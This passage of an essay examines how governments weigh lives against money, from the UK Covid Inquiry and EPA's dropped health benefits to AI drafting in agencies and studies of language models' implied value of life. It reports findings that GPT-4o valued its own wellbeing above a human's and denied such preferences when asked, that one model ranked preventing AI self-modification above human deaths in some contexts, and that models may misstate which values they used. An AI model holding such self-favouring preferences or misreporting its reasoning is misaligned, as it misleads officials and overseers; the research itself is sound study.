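Ministers' public message also helped hide value choices. Hugo Keith, the Inquiry's lead counsel, read out Sunak's earlier complaint to the *Spectator* magazine that ministers had a script in which there was "no trade-off", because protecting health was good for the economy. Sunak told the Inquiry that a simple message was a reasonable way to get people to comply, but that it limited broader conversation about other harms. The script had some basis, as Lombardelli also held that controlling the virus was the best thing for the economy.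 But that could be true of the first lockdown without being true of keeping pubs shut for another month.

Cooperation improved later in 2020. *Witness Statement of James Benford* (2025) describes a weekly meeting of analysts from the Treasury, the health department and other bodies that began that autumn. Benford, who ran the Treasury's economics group, found it "invaluable" and credits it with a shared body of analysis for the 2021 plan to lift restrictions. Robert Harrison, who led analysis in the government's Covid taskforce, was less satisfied. He had come from national security, where the Joint Intelligence Committee gives ministers a single version of the evidence, and he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) he was struck that domestic policy had nothing like it.

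The Inquiry would like the government to develop a single model of the epidemic and the economy, which Lombardelli considered unworkable. With such a model, analysts would at least have to use the same counterfactual for deaths and output, but the value choice could still stay hidden. The model by Eichenbaum and his colleagues combined the epidemic and the economy, but its value of a life was implicit in the discount rate.

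### The exchange with Sunak over QALYs

On 11 December 2023 Keith questioned Sunak, by then prime minister, about reopening the economy in the summer of 2020. He asked whether Sunak had known at the end of June that the government's scientific advisers considered the plan to be at the riskier end of the spectrum.

Sunak answered partly by describing research by professors of medicine and economics at Imperial and Manchester, which he hadn't known about at the time. He said they had applied quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to the first lockdown, and that their analysis suggested its costs had probably exceeded its benefits. Keith cut in, "I'm so sorry, I don't want to get into quality life assurance models." He then returned to the advisers' warnings.

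The next day, UnHerd (2023), a British opinion website, called Sunak's remark a "striking admission" and criticised Keith for not knowing the most basic method of health policy analysis. Keith did get the name wrong, but he had asked what Sunak knew in June 2020, and research that Sunak first saw later couldn't show that.

Neither Sunak nor Keith mentioned the value assigned to a QALY, on which the result depends. Sunak's description fits the work of Miles and his colleagues, who used the National Health Service's value of £30,000. At £60,000, the Treasury's own value while Sunak ran it, their scenario most favourable to lockdown shows a gain instead of a loss. Sunak called the method "a tool of health", and listeners could easily have mistaken its result for a medical finding. By stopping him, Keith lost the chance to ask what value the professors had used and why.

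### The Inquiry's recommendations and the government's response

The Inquiry concluded that the Treasury had been wrong to rely so confidently on its own modelling. It called on the department to have full economic analysis, including counterfactuals, ready from the start of any future pandemic. In a written statement to Parliament, Prime Minister Keir Starmer acknowledged the finding that advice had lacked "proper economic and social modelling" (Hansard, 2025).

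Two of the report's 19 formal recommendations are relevant to this problem. The first is that, in an emergency, the government should routinely publish its scientific, economic and social advice unless it has a good reason not to. The second is that a central taskforce should commission this advice and bring it together. The call for better Treasury modelling is not one of the formal recommendations.

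In its March 2026 response, the UK Government (2026) described draft plans for a pandemic taskforce in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates policy. It was more guarded about publishing advice, promising to release SAGE's papers as soon as practicable but otherwise leaving "the government of the day" to judge the risks of release. It made no specific commitment on economic advice, and it passed findings outside the 19 recommendations to policy teams to consider.

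Even if the government followed both recommendations, ministers could still impose or refuse a lockdown without saying how they had weighed deaths against lost income. Publication would at least let outsiders see both sides of the calculation and work out the price of a life implied by the decision.

### A benefit left out of the total

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) decision to stop pricing the health benefits of cleaner air came in a regulation on gas turbines, which many power plants use. The regulation limits nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. According to *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*, a note by the law firm Taft, the formal comparison in EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) covers only what companies would spend or save.

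Besides complaining of false precision, the agency argued that the effects had become more uncertain as emissions fell. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, disputes this and defends the earlier methods as peer-reviewed and decades old. The agency presents the change as a temporary pause while it improves its models, according to *EPA Halts Monetizing Health Benefits of PM2.5 and Ozone*, a news digest from Particle.news. It will keep estimating emissions in the meantime.

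Uncertainty about a rule's health benefits is a reason to publish a range of estimates. Suppose a rule costs companies $300 million and its health benefits could be worth anywhere from $100 million to $900 million. The net result is between a loss of $200 million and a gain of $600 million. If the agency gives no dollar figure for the health benefits, the only total is a loss of $300 million, which is worse than the worst case its evidence supports. The costs to companies are also forecasts, but EPA still gives them in dollars.

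Rudner's argument also applies here. The agency requires more certainty to count a benefit than to count a cost, so it treats overstating the value of clean air as a worse mistake than understating it. It could defend that position, for example by arguing that inflated benefits led earlier administrations to burden industry for little gain. But that would be an argument about which mistake matters more, and the agency presented its decision as a statistical correction.

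*EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that Mary Rice, a lung specialist at Harvard, is concerned about how the change could affect people's health. Joe Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, told Bloomberg Law that the old analyses had helped the public see the value of the agency's actions (*Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*). Readers can still find how many tonnes of pollution a rule prevents, but to compare that with the rule's costs, they would have to work out for themselves how many deaths each tonne causes and what preventing those deaths is worth.

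When officials quote a total, even a careful reader may not notice that it omits the costs or the benefits. In 2026 members of the Trump administration claimed to be saving Americans more than $1.3 trillion by ending limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. McDonald (2026) found in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* that the figure left out every benefit of those limits. In one of its own calculations, EPA found that ending the limits could cost the country billions of dollars.

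## How language models are used in government policy analysis

Government analysts increasingly use language models, AI systems that answer questions and draft documents, to prepare advice for ministers and regulators. Most documented uses are modest, such as sorting public comments or searching for research, but some officials want models to draft regulations, including the passages that justify them. Even the modest uses involve value choices, because a tool that selects ten lockdown studies for an official also affects which estimate of deaths, and which price per death, the official sees.

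### Live use in American agencies

US agencies must consider public comments before they issue a regulation, and one proposal can attract hundreds of thousands. Contractors used to photocopy, clip and sort the comments by hand, according to the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses a generative AI tool to classify commenters as for, against or neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The Department of Transportation uses AI to group comments and detect their sentiment.

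Such labels can hide a disagreement about values. Someone who supports a clean-air rule but thinks the agency put too low a price on old people's deaths would be labeled a supporter, and officials who read only the totals would never see the objection.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, used a language model for a task much closer to a decision. In 2025 its staff asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. A lawsuit over the cancelled grants revealed the practice, Government Executive reports.

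DOGE proposed using AI to repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The expected wave of repeals didn't appear on schedule, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. A DOGE associate built a tool called SweetREX that could find rules to cut, draft the proposals and analyse the public comments, with human review at each agency's discretion. In *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen, Skerry says it is unclear whether DOGE ever used SweetREX.

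### The Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Google's Gemini to write regulations. The department makes safety rules for aircraft, pipelines and freight trains, and its guidance sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.2 million. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at a later meeting, "We want good enough." He wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

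One employee recalled that during the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text. The presenter called most of what goes into a rule's preamble "word salad", but the preamble is where an agency explains its reasons. That makes it a natural place to look for the value of a life the agency used for a safety rule, and why it chose that value.

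A staff member told ProPublica that the U.S. Department of Transportation had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it hadn't yet published. The department's AI policy, dated 26 August 2026, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results used in a final action document (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The policy still gives its effective date as "July XX". It also requires prompts and outputs to be deleted after seven days, unless staff have saved them as official records. As a result, there may be no record of whether an official told Gemini to use $14.2 million or left the figure open.

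Human review will be hard to do well in a department that has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) points out that agencies must offer a "full analytical defense" of any model that informs a rule. Ascher thinks merely proofreading a language model's draft may not satisfy the law, though no court has tested the argument. To bring such a case, a challenger would first have to know that AI had drafted the rule. Agencies don't acknowledge this in specific rulemakings, according to legal scholar Bridget Dooling's abstract in *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

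### Policy Atlas and other British pilots

British departments have mostly tried language models as research assistants. Policy Atlas, a tool from the innovation foundation Nesta, searches a database of more than 400 million academic works and another of more than 20 million policy documents, then returns a summary with citations. Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking* reports that roughly 100 people in government had piloted it by September 2026. A test version of the evidence search is in use, but Nesta still lists value-for-money analysis, where a price per life would matter most, as a future feature.

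*What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that forty of the tool's users worked at the health department and ten at the Cabinet Office. A research officer at the health department said the tool had saved a great deal of time finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before.

The Department for Business and Trade built a similar prototype, which suggests themes for a review and recommends papers for closer reading (*Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that AI projects were slow to move beyond pilots and that departments kept repeating one another's work.

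### Choosing the options and the studies

Suppose a new virus much like COVID-19 appears, and an official asks a language model whether a lockdown would be worth its cost. The model can search the studies from 2020 and 2021.

Asking only whether to lock down omits the targeted restrictions that did better in Acemoglu's study. A good tool could correct this. Many of Nesta's interviewees hoped Policy Atlas would widen the range of options, and a former Cabinet Office official complained to Nesta about "the parochial nature of UK policy". But a language model can also make the problem worse because, as Ascher warns, such systems tend to reinforce the premises of a prompt. An official who asks how many lives lockdown would save may get a different picture from one who asks how much damage it would do.

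Nesta plans for Policy Atlas to compare options against a "do-nothing baseline", which in an epidemic could mean either unchanged behaviour or voluntary distancing. If a language model combines figures from several papers without checking which baseline each one uses, it can produce an absurd result that describes no real policy. Dividing Thunström's $7.2 trillion cost by the 16,000 American deaths in the higher of Herby's estimates gives a switching value of $450 million per death. Dividing Broughel and Kotrous's lowest cost, $0.21 trillion, by Thunström's 1.24 million deaths gives about $170,000 per death.

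The choice of studies also depends on what counts as strong evidence. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes how Policy Atlas scores evidence. One GPT model screens each document for relevance, and another reads its title and abstract and assigns it to a category. Fixed rules then score each category, with systematic reviews and meta-analyses highest and expert opinion lowest. Nesta adopted these rules after an earlier version, in which a language model awarded up to five stars, gave inconsistent ratings that users couldn't interpret.

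Under that ranking, Herby's meta-analysis should start with the highest score. Epidemiologists mainly criticize its methods, but those criticisms would not change a score based on study type. An official who relied on the score would see an estimate that thousands of American deaths were prevented ranked above simulations that put the number at more than a million.

The classifier can also put documents in the wrong category. Its best version matched human labels on 76.7% of 90 documents, so it got about 21 wrong. Nesta is more open about its rankings than most human literature searches are. It acknowledges that its hierarchy reflects "a particular evidence-based worldview", and it keeps lower-ranked documents visible and explains each label so that users can disagree.

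### Four ways of reading the same documents

*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, compared four ways of analysing 63 United Nations documents about AI. Each involved labelling important passages and grouping the labels into themes.

Five experts who read the documents themselves noticed unstated assumptions and relationships that the AI methods missed. A statistical program that looks for words that occur together produced 14 rough topics at very little cost, but no supporting quotations. A customised version of GPT-4 in a chat window produced 713 labels, each with a quotation, and the researchers built 12 themes from them. The researchers had to check its output throughout because it sometimes failed to follow instructions or produced spurious results.

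The fourth method was a script that sent every document to a GPT model with fixed instructions. It produced 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which further processing reduced to nine. Turobov and Coyle wrote the criteria for merging themes, and they point out that whoever writes them decides which themes exist. In a review of lockdown studies, if a rule merged school closures with business closures under "economic disruption", ministers would not see lost childhood listed as a separate concern.

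All four methods found the same core subjects, including human rights and security, but they differed in speed, cost, depth and control. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among them, because the right balance depends on what the institution needs and who will be accountable for the result. They tested the methods on one set of documents with a model from 2024. Newer models would probably follow instructions better, but that wouldn't settle which themes to merge.

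### Choosing which effects count

A language model that accurately summarises the pandemic studies will leave out what they left out, such as schooling and liberty. If an official instead asks it to list everything that matters, what the list includes and omits will affect how much weight each consideration gets.

An experiment with local climate policies illustrates this. Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, had GPT-4 score 13 policies from 1 to 10 on 11 criteria. Two concerned climate change, namely cutting emissions and adapting to warming. The other nine concerned quality of life, and ranged from health and the economy to aesthetics and "moral considerations". The team gave every criterion equal weight and ranked the policies with a standard method called TOPSIS, which compares each one with an imaginary best policy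 and an imaginary worst:

Score = distance from worst ÷ (distance from worst + distance from best)

The ranking changed with the criteria that the team included:

| Policy | Rank on all 11 criteria | Rank on quality of life | Rank on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets designed for all users | 1 | 1 | joint 4 |
| Nature-based projects, such as wetlands | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Electric municipal vehicles | 7 | 9 | 2 |
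| Plastic bag ban | 10 | 8 | 13 |

Although the criteria were weighted equally, quality of life received nine-elevenths of the total weight because nine of the 11 criteria concerned it. A similar exercise on lockdown, with one criterion each for deaths, income, schooling, loneliness, liberty and delayed care, would give deaths a sixth of the weight.

Although the criteria had equal weights, the moral criterion had less influence because GPT-4 gave the policies similar moral scores, which can hardly change a ranking. It scored 11 of the policies between 8 and 10 for moral considerations, including 10 out of 10 for electric municipal vehicles. Members of the research team also rated nine of those 11, and their moral scores ranged from 2 to 5 out of 5.

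GPT-4 and the human scorers ranked the same four policies highest among the 11 that both scored. They disagreed more about the rest. For example, the human scorers ranked food rescue programmes fifth, while GPT-4 ranked them tenth. The human scorers were mostly students rather than experts and used only the quality-of-life criteria, so the comparison is a weak test of whether GPT-4's scores were right. Bina and colleagues offer the scores as a first draft for public debate, which is a reasonable use. They used a single template for their questions, so it is unclear how much the scores depend on its wording.

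### Filling in a missing value and summarising the result

A language model can't compare deaths with money unless it has a value for a death or a year of life. If an official doesn't supply one, the model may take it from a document it finds or from patterns in its training data. A search of the lockdown literature could return either £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) or Layard's £750,000. In the British calculation most favourable to lockdown, replacing the lower value with the higher one turns a loss of £66 billion into a gain of £3.1 trillion.

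No language model is known to have chosen the value of a life in any of the government uses described here. It may have happened, since agencies seldom disclose where they use AI. The concern is an inference from how the tools work and from tests in which researchers asked models to trade lives against money. Where an official value exists, as at the Department of Transportation, a careful employee should notice if a draft uses a different one. The risk is greater for effects with no standard price, such as a lost term of school, because a reviewer has nothing to check the figure against.

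The last step is the summary, where people can easily leave out a value, as Sunak left out the value of a QALY in his evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry. A language model that condenses the same research to one line could also omit it. One line has room for the value, since "a loss of £66 billion at £30,000 per QALY, a gain at £60,000" would fit within DOGE's limit of 120 characters.

### How this differs from a spreadsheet

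An analyst who inherits a spreadsheet can find the value of a statistical life (VSL), the discount rate and the number of deaths in its cells. A language model has no comparable list of assumptions to inspect, so its answer may depend on a value that appears nowhere in the text. If asked afterwards which value it used, the model may give a plausible but false account.

Rewording a question can change a language model's answer, whereas a spreadsheet gives the same total unless someone changes an input. Even in Nesta's fairly simple task of naming a study's type, accuracy varied with both the prompt and the model.

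One system can also serve many departments. If Gemini tended to suggest a high or low value for a year of life, the same bias could enter rules on roads, medicines and air quality at once. Official manuals already set a single number for use across government, and consistency has advantages. But the numbers in manuals are public, so when the White House changed its discount rate, everyone could see the change and argue about it. A company could change a model's tendencies in an update without knowing it. An article in Notice & Comment argues that agencies and courts need at least some information on how a model was trained, and that the rules for buying commercial software make this information hard to get.

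Language models have otherwise changed little in policy analysis. A value choice can also be hidden in a spreadsheet, as one was in the Treasury's unpublished analysis, which nearly everyone outside the Treasury was unable to see. Whether an agency uses a spreadsheet or a language model, someone has to decide which harms to count, and American courts hold the agency rather than the computer responsible for that decision.

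### The case for cheaper tests of assumptions

Language models could also make value choices easier to see. They can write and run the code for a calculation like Miles's, so in an afternoon an official could repeat it with every official value per QALY, several estimates of deaths and both versions of the counterfactual. With faster tools, ministers might have seen the Treasury's 2020 "sweet spot" result together with the later tests that cast doubt on it.

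Much policy gets no such analysis. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer. Even an imperfect search of the evidence is better than that. Careful human analysis can also be very slow. Nesta's own comparison of more than 30 obesity policies took two years.

The economist James Broughel, who valued lockdown's benefits by lost production, doubts that more analysis will mean better decisions. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) argues that if officials' incentives stay the same, AI may simply give them better-looking justifications. For example, the earlier table of British figures has ten combinations of QALY value and years lost per death, and lockdown passes the cost-benefit test in three and fails it in seven. An official could use AI to run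 all ten in a minute, then publish only the one that suits the minister.

Nick Caputo, the legal scholar whom Broughel was answering, accepts that agencies need better incentives. He replies that Congress, courts and the public could use the same technology to check an agency's reasoning. This could work well against selective reporting, because an outsider could rerun the calculation with the combinations the official left out. But the outsider would need to know the inputs, and an agency that deletes its prompts after a week may no longer have them.

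## What trade-offs between lives and money language models show

Outsiders can't recover prompts that an agency has deleted, but they can test the language model the agency used. Researchers have made models choose between outcomes, such as lives saved in two countries. They have also asked models for advice, such as whether a household should vote for a new tax. In a third situation, an official asks for a cost-benefit analysis and the model has to supply a number, such as the value of a statistical life (VSL). A model's answers can differ across these situations, and only the number goes straight into the analysis.

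### How researchers measure an implied exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred the preferences of 23 language models from a large number of small choices. Their standard question described two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only A or B as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. They then looked for the utilities, or scores, that best fitted all the choices:

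Probability of choosing X over Y = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) ÷ √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, and σ² measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next. The function Φ, from the normal distribution, converts the gap between the two outcomes' averages into a probability. If both variances are 0.5, the model picks X half the time when the averages are equal and 84% of the time when X's average is higher by 1.

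To find an exchange rate, the team asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve:

Utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose the curves for lives saved in two countries both have an *a* of 1, while *b* is 2.3 for the first country and 0 for the second. One life in the first country then has a utility of 2.3. Ten lives in the second country have the same utility, because ln(10) is about 2.3, so the implied exchange rate is ten to one.

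Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

The formula can turn a weak preference into a large ratio. When two curves have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e*^(gap in *b* / *a*). A gap of 0.5 gives a rate of 1.6 if *a* is 1, but 12 if *a* is 0.2. A low *a* means that the number of lives at stake has little effect on the model's preferences. A rate of ten to one could therefore come from a strong preference for Japanese lives, or from a weak one combined with a low *a*. Surveys of what people would pay for safety have the same weakness.

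The curve also conflicts with the usual cost-benefit formula for a lockdown, which gives every prevented death in an age group the same value. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so the implied price per life depends on how many lives are saved.

### Newer models and different contexts

The largest models' choices rarely contradicted one another. Less than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes included lives saved among people of different religions and nationalities. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for checking, so GPT-4o is not the only model with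 coherent rankings.

The rankings are less stable when the model is doing a task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put the same forced choices to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made each choice either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes included preventing a death in each of seven world regions and gaining or owing sums of up to $100 million.

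The broad order hardly changed across contexts, with saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The ratio of one outcome's utility to another's also varied. For a typical pair, the highest ratio was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied most, at 3.68 times. It ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions when the task was the school essay, but for none of them when it had no task.

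When human lives were compared with $1 million or $100 million, the ratio changed by a factor of about 1.9. Trhlik and colleagues interpret this as the money value of a life nearly doubling, which is exact only if utility rises in proportion to money. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the dollar value of a life changes by even more. A doubling was enough to reverse the conclusion of the British lockdown calculation.

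When models were asked with no task, their answers often differed more from the rest than the answers they gave in a task, so asking this way does not reveal a model's true underlying values. The team did not test a briefing for a minister, which would be another context.

### Whether forced choices create the preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the 11 countries it had ranked in the original exchange-rate test. On a five-point scale whose midpoint meant "no preference", GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair of countries. Without the midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. The paper concludes that the question format largely creates the answers, and that the unequal values are not evidence of a deep bias.

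They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, but that difference can't explain why the ranking vanished on one scale and returned on the other. The best reply on behalf of Mazeika and colleagues is that a model with no preference should pick each country about half the time once the order of the options is balanced, so a stable ranking needs some explanation. A model could also answer "no preference" because it was trained to do so when a question sounds discriminatory.

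A consistent preference isn't necessarily a strong one, however. Someone who always takes the blue mug when told to choose may not be willing to pay a penny more for it. The exchange-rate questions test strength by comparing one life with several, but they work only if the model's answers depend on the numbers. One way to settle the matter is to keep the neutral option and make the numbers unequal. A model that values all lives equally should then prefer saving ten Americans to saving one Japanese person. If it still answered "no preference", it would be avoiding the question.

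The neutral scale is the more realistic test for most government work, because officials seldom have to choose between an American and a Japanese person, and an adviser can nearly always treat their lives as equal.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences influence anything besides the models' choices. They had models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The models were told that if their entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Other models, which did not know about the prize, preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the writing models were simply told to try hard, the judges preferred the better-motivated version 76.8% of the time.

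The fitted utilities therefore don't seem to be goals that a model works toward, but they may still affect what it recommends. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

### GPT-5.4 and Americans choosing between lives

None of this shows whether a model's trade-offs resemble people's. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared the two by giving GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories. Each story described someone's work, family, friendships, income and death in a few paragraphs. The people answered the question, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

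The team randomly varied the details of 28 stories. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and income from two-thirds to four-thirds of the norm for the person's job. Some versions mentioned hardship at work or good health before the final illness. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to match the adult population. The human results were unpublished when GPT-5.4 made its choices, so it could not have learned them from its training text.

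Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4's answers predicted a randomly chosen person's choice better than another person's did, matching it about 66% of the time when the model answered immediately and about 68% when it reasoned first.

Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. When asked about the same pair four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time. After adjusting for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in an average pair 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% prefer the other. They estimate that GPT-5.4 picks the majority's choice 86% of the time when it answers immediately and 92% when it reasons first.

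Predicting choices is easier than matching the rate at which people trade income for years of life. To compare those rates, the team measured how strongly each detail affected the choices, then divided the effect of a longer life by the effect of a higher income. Random answers weaken both effects equally, so they don't distort the result. With the human figures set at 1, the results are:

| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
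|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a longer life | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Effect of a higher income | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Longer life, valued in income | 1 | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Avoiding hardship at work, valued in income | 1 | 0.69 | 1.75 |

When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it valued a longer life about 45% more than people did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it valued a longer life more than twice as much as people did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at estimating how they weigh income against years of life. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning directs attention to a story's most striking features, while weighing income against years may depend more on intuition.

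Gaps of this size could change the verdict on lockdown. In the British calculation with five quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per death, lockdown breaks even at £90,000 per QALY. If the public's true value were £60,000 and a model overstated it by the same proportions as GPT-5.4 did, an immediate answer would imply about £87,000, and lockdown would narrowly fail. An answer after reasoning would imply about £136,000, and lockdown would pass easily.

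### Whether a match with average preferences would be enough

Life stories avoid two weaknesses of wage studies, because they can be used with any adult and don't ask anyone to judge a tiny risk. If a later model reliably predicted how people choose between such lives, it would provide useful evidence of their preferences and a cheap way to test a survey before paying for a large one.

The match would still need checking for each new use. A match for American adults in 2025 is weak evidence of what British pensioners would have paid to avoid COVID-19. Abdel Haq and colleagues see their method as a complement to human data, but they also hope it could reach populations that researchers can't survey. Nobody could check the answers for those populations.

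An average also hides disagreement. If a fifth of people truly prefer the other life, a policy based on the majority's trade-off will suit them badly. The team gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex and family situation, and then added their attitudes to money, risk and long life. Neither set of details improved its predictions of their choices much. An official who wanted separate values for different groups, for example to compare age rules, couldn't rely on the model to estimate them accurately.

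Even if a model matched everyone's preferences perfectly, the largest difficulty would remain, which is that the people in the study chose lives for themselves, while a government deciding on a lockdown burdens some people to protect others. Averaging private choices doesn't determine how to divide that burden. Accurate predictions of preferences can be one input, but ministers would still have to decide whether to use private preferences at all, rather than a budget threshold like NICE's.

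### What models recommend when asked for advice

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with doctors on medical decisions where experts disagree about values. It uses 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient against their will or let them go. Twelve models, in the role of an experienced physician, answered every case ten times, and 25 American doctors answered once.

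In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. The models varied far less. Eleven of the 12 gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent where doctors were divided. Their written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, but the recommendation was often the same every time.

When the team removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options. This weakens the objection that models express preferences only when told to choose. But the question still offered only two options, and a doctor in a real clinic can often find a third.

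The team then estimated how much weight each adviser gave to four values: the patient's own wishes (autonomy), the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. As a group, the doctors gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight. Four models, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%. The other eight models were no further from the doctors' average than most individual doctors were.

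These percentages depend on how physicians labelled the options. After other physicians relabelled them, only six of the 12 models kept the same top priority, although the comparison with doctors mostly held. Lockdowns, like the psychiatric cases, set people's own wishes against preventing harm, but a model's advice on psychiatric patients can't be used to infer its advice on lockdowns. The effect of scale does carry over, because a widely used model gives the same advice everywhere, whereas a doctor with unusual priorities affects one group of patients.

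Advice about money can change with the user's country. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, had five models decide whether a user should accept payment for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They changed only the user's country, across 193 countries, and offered between $1 and $25. The lowest acceptable payments, averaged over three wordings of the question, were:

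| Model | Europe | Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $20.70 | $13.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $6.60 | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.30 | $1.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $8.80 | $4.60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $18.50 | $16.50 |

Every model valued Europeans' time most, and all but Mistral valued Africans' time least. For DeepSeek and GLM, average income explains more than 80% of the variation in these values between countries. The objection to giving poor countries a lower VSL can also be raised against this pattern.

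The choice of model affected the price of an hour even more than the user's continent did. Mistral's price for an African user's hour was higher than DeepSeek's for a European's. Under one of the three wordings, Mistral's price was the maximum of $25 in every country, so its true figure could be higher. A department valuing travel time for a road scheme could therefore estimate a benefit several times larger with one model than with another.

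Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) studied a question closer to lockdowns in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, covering 24 rights, mild and severe restrictions, and three circumstances (normal times, civil unrest and a natural disaster). They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 also scored the written answers from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement).

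Models accepted severe restrictions much more readily in an emergency, and most readily after a natural disaster. The rights they were most willing to limit included education and freedom of movement, both of which lockdowns restricted. None of the circumstances tested was an epidemic, so the result only suggests how these models might have treated a lockdown.

The answers also depended on the language and the answer format, which shouldn't matter. Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and GPT-3.5's average was 2.82 in Spanish but 4.6 in Hindi. Some models gave different answers when they rated an action on a scale than when they wrote a paragraph about it.

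Instructions had the strongest effect. The team told each model to be a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average score differed by 3.10 between the two roles, out of a possible 4. When told to defend authority, Google's Gemma 3 came close to endorsing everything, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.4. A department that tells a model to support the government's priorities could therefore unintentionally change the model's advice on civil liberties.

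### Which validity tests a price on life should pass

No measurement can show that a model values a life correctly, because no correct value exists to compare it with. Economists who use surveys to value clean rivers have had the same problem for decades. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies these survey methods to language models. The study asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a tax of $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, and collected 16,200 votes.

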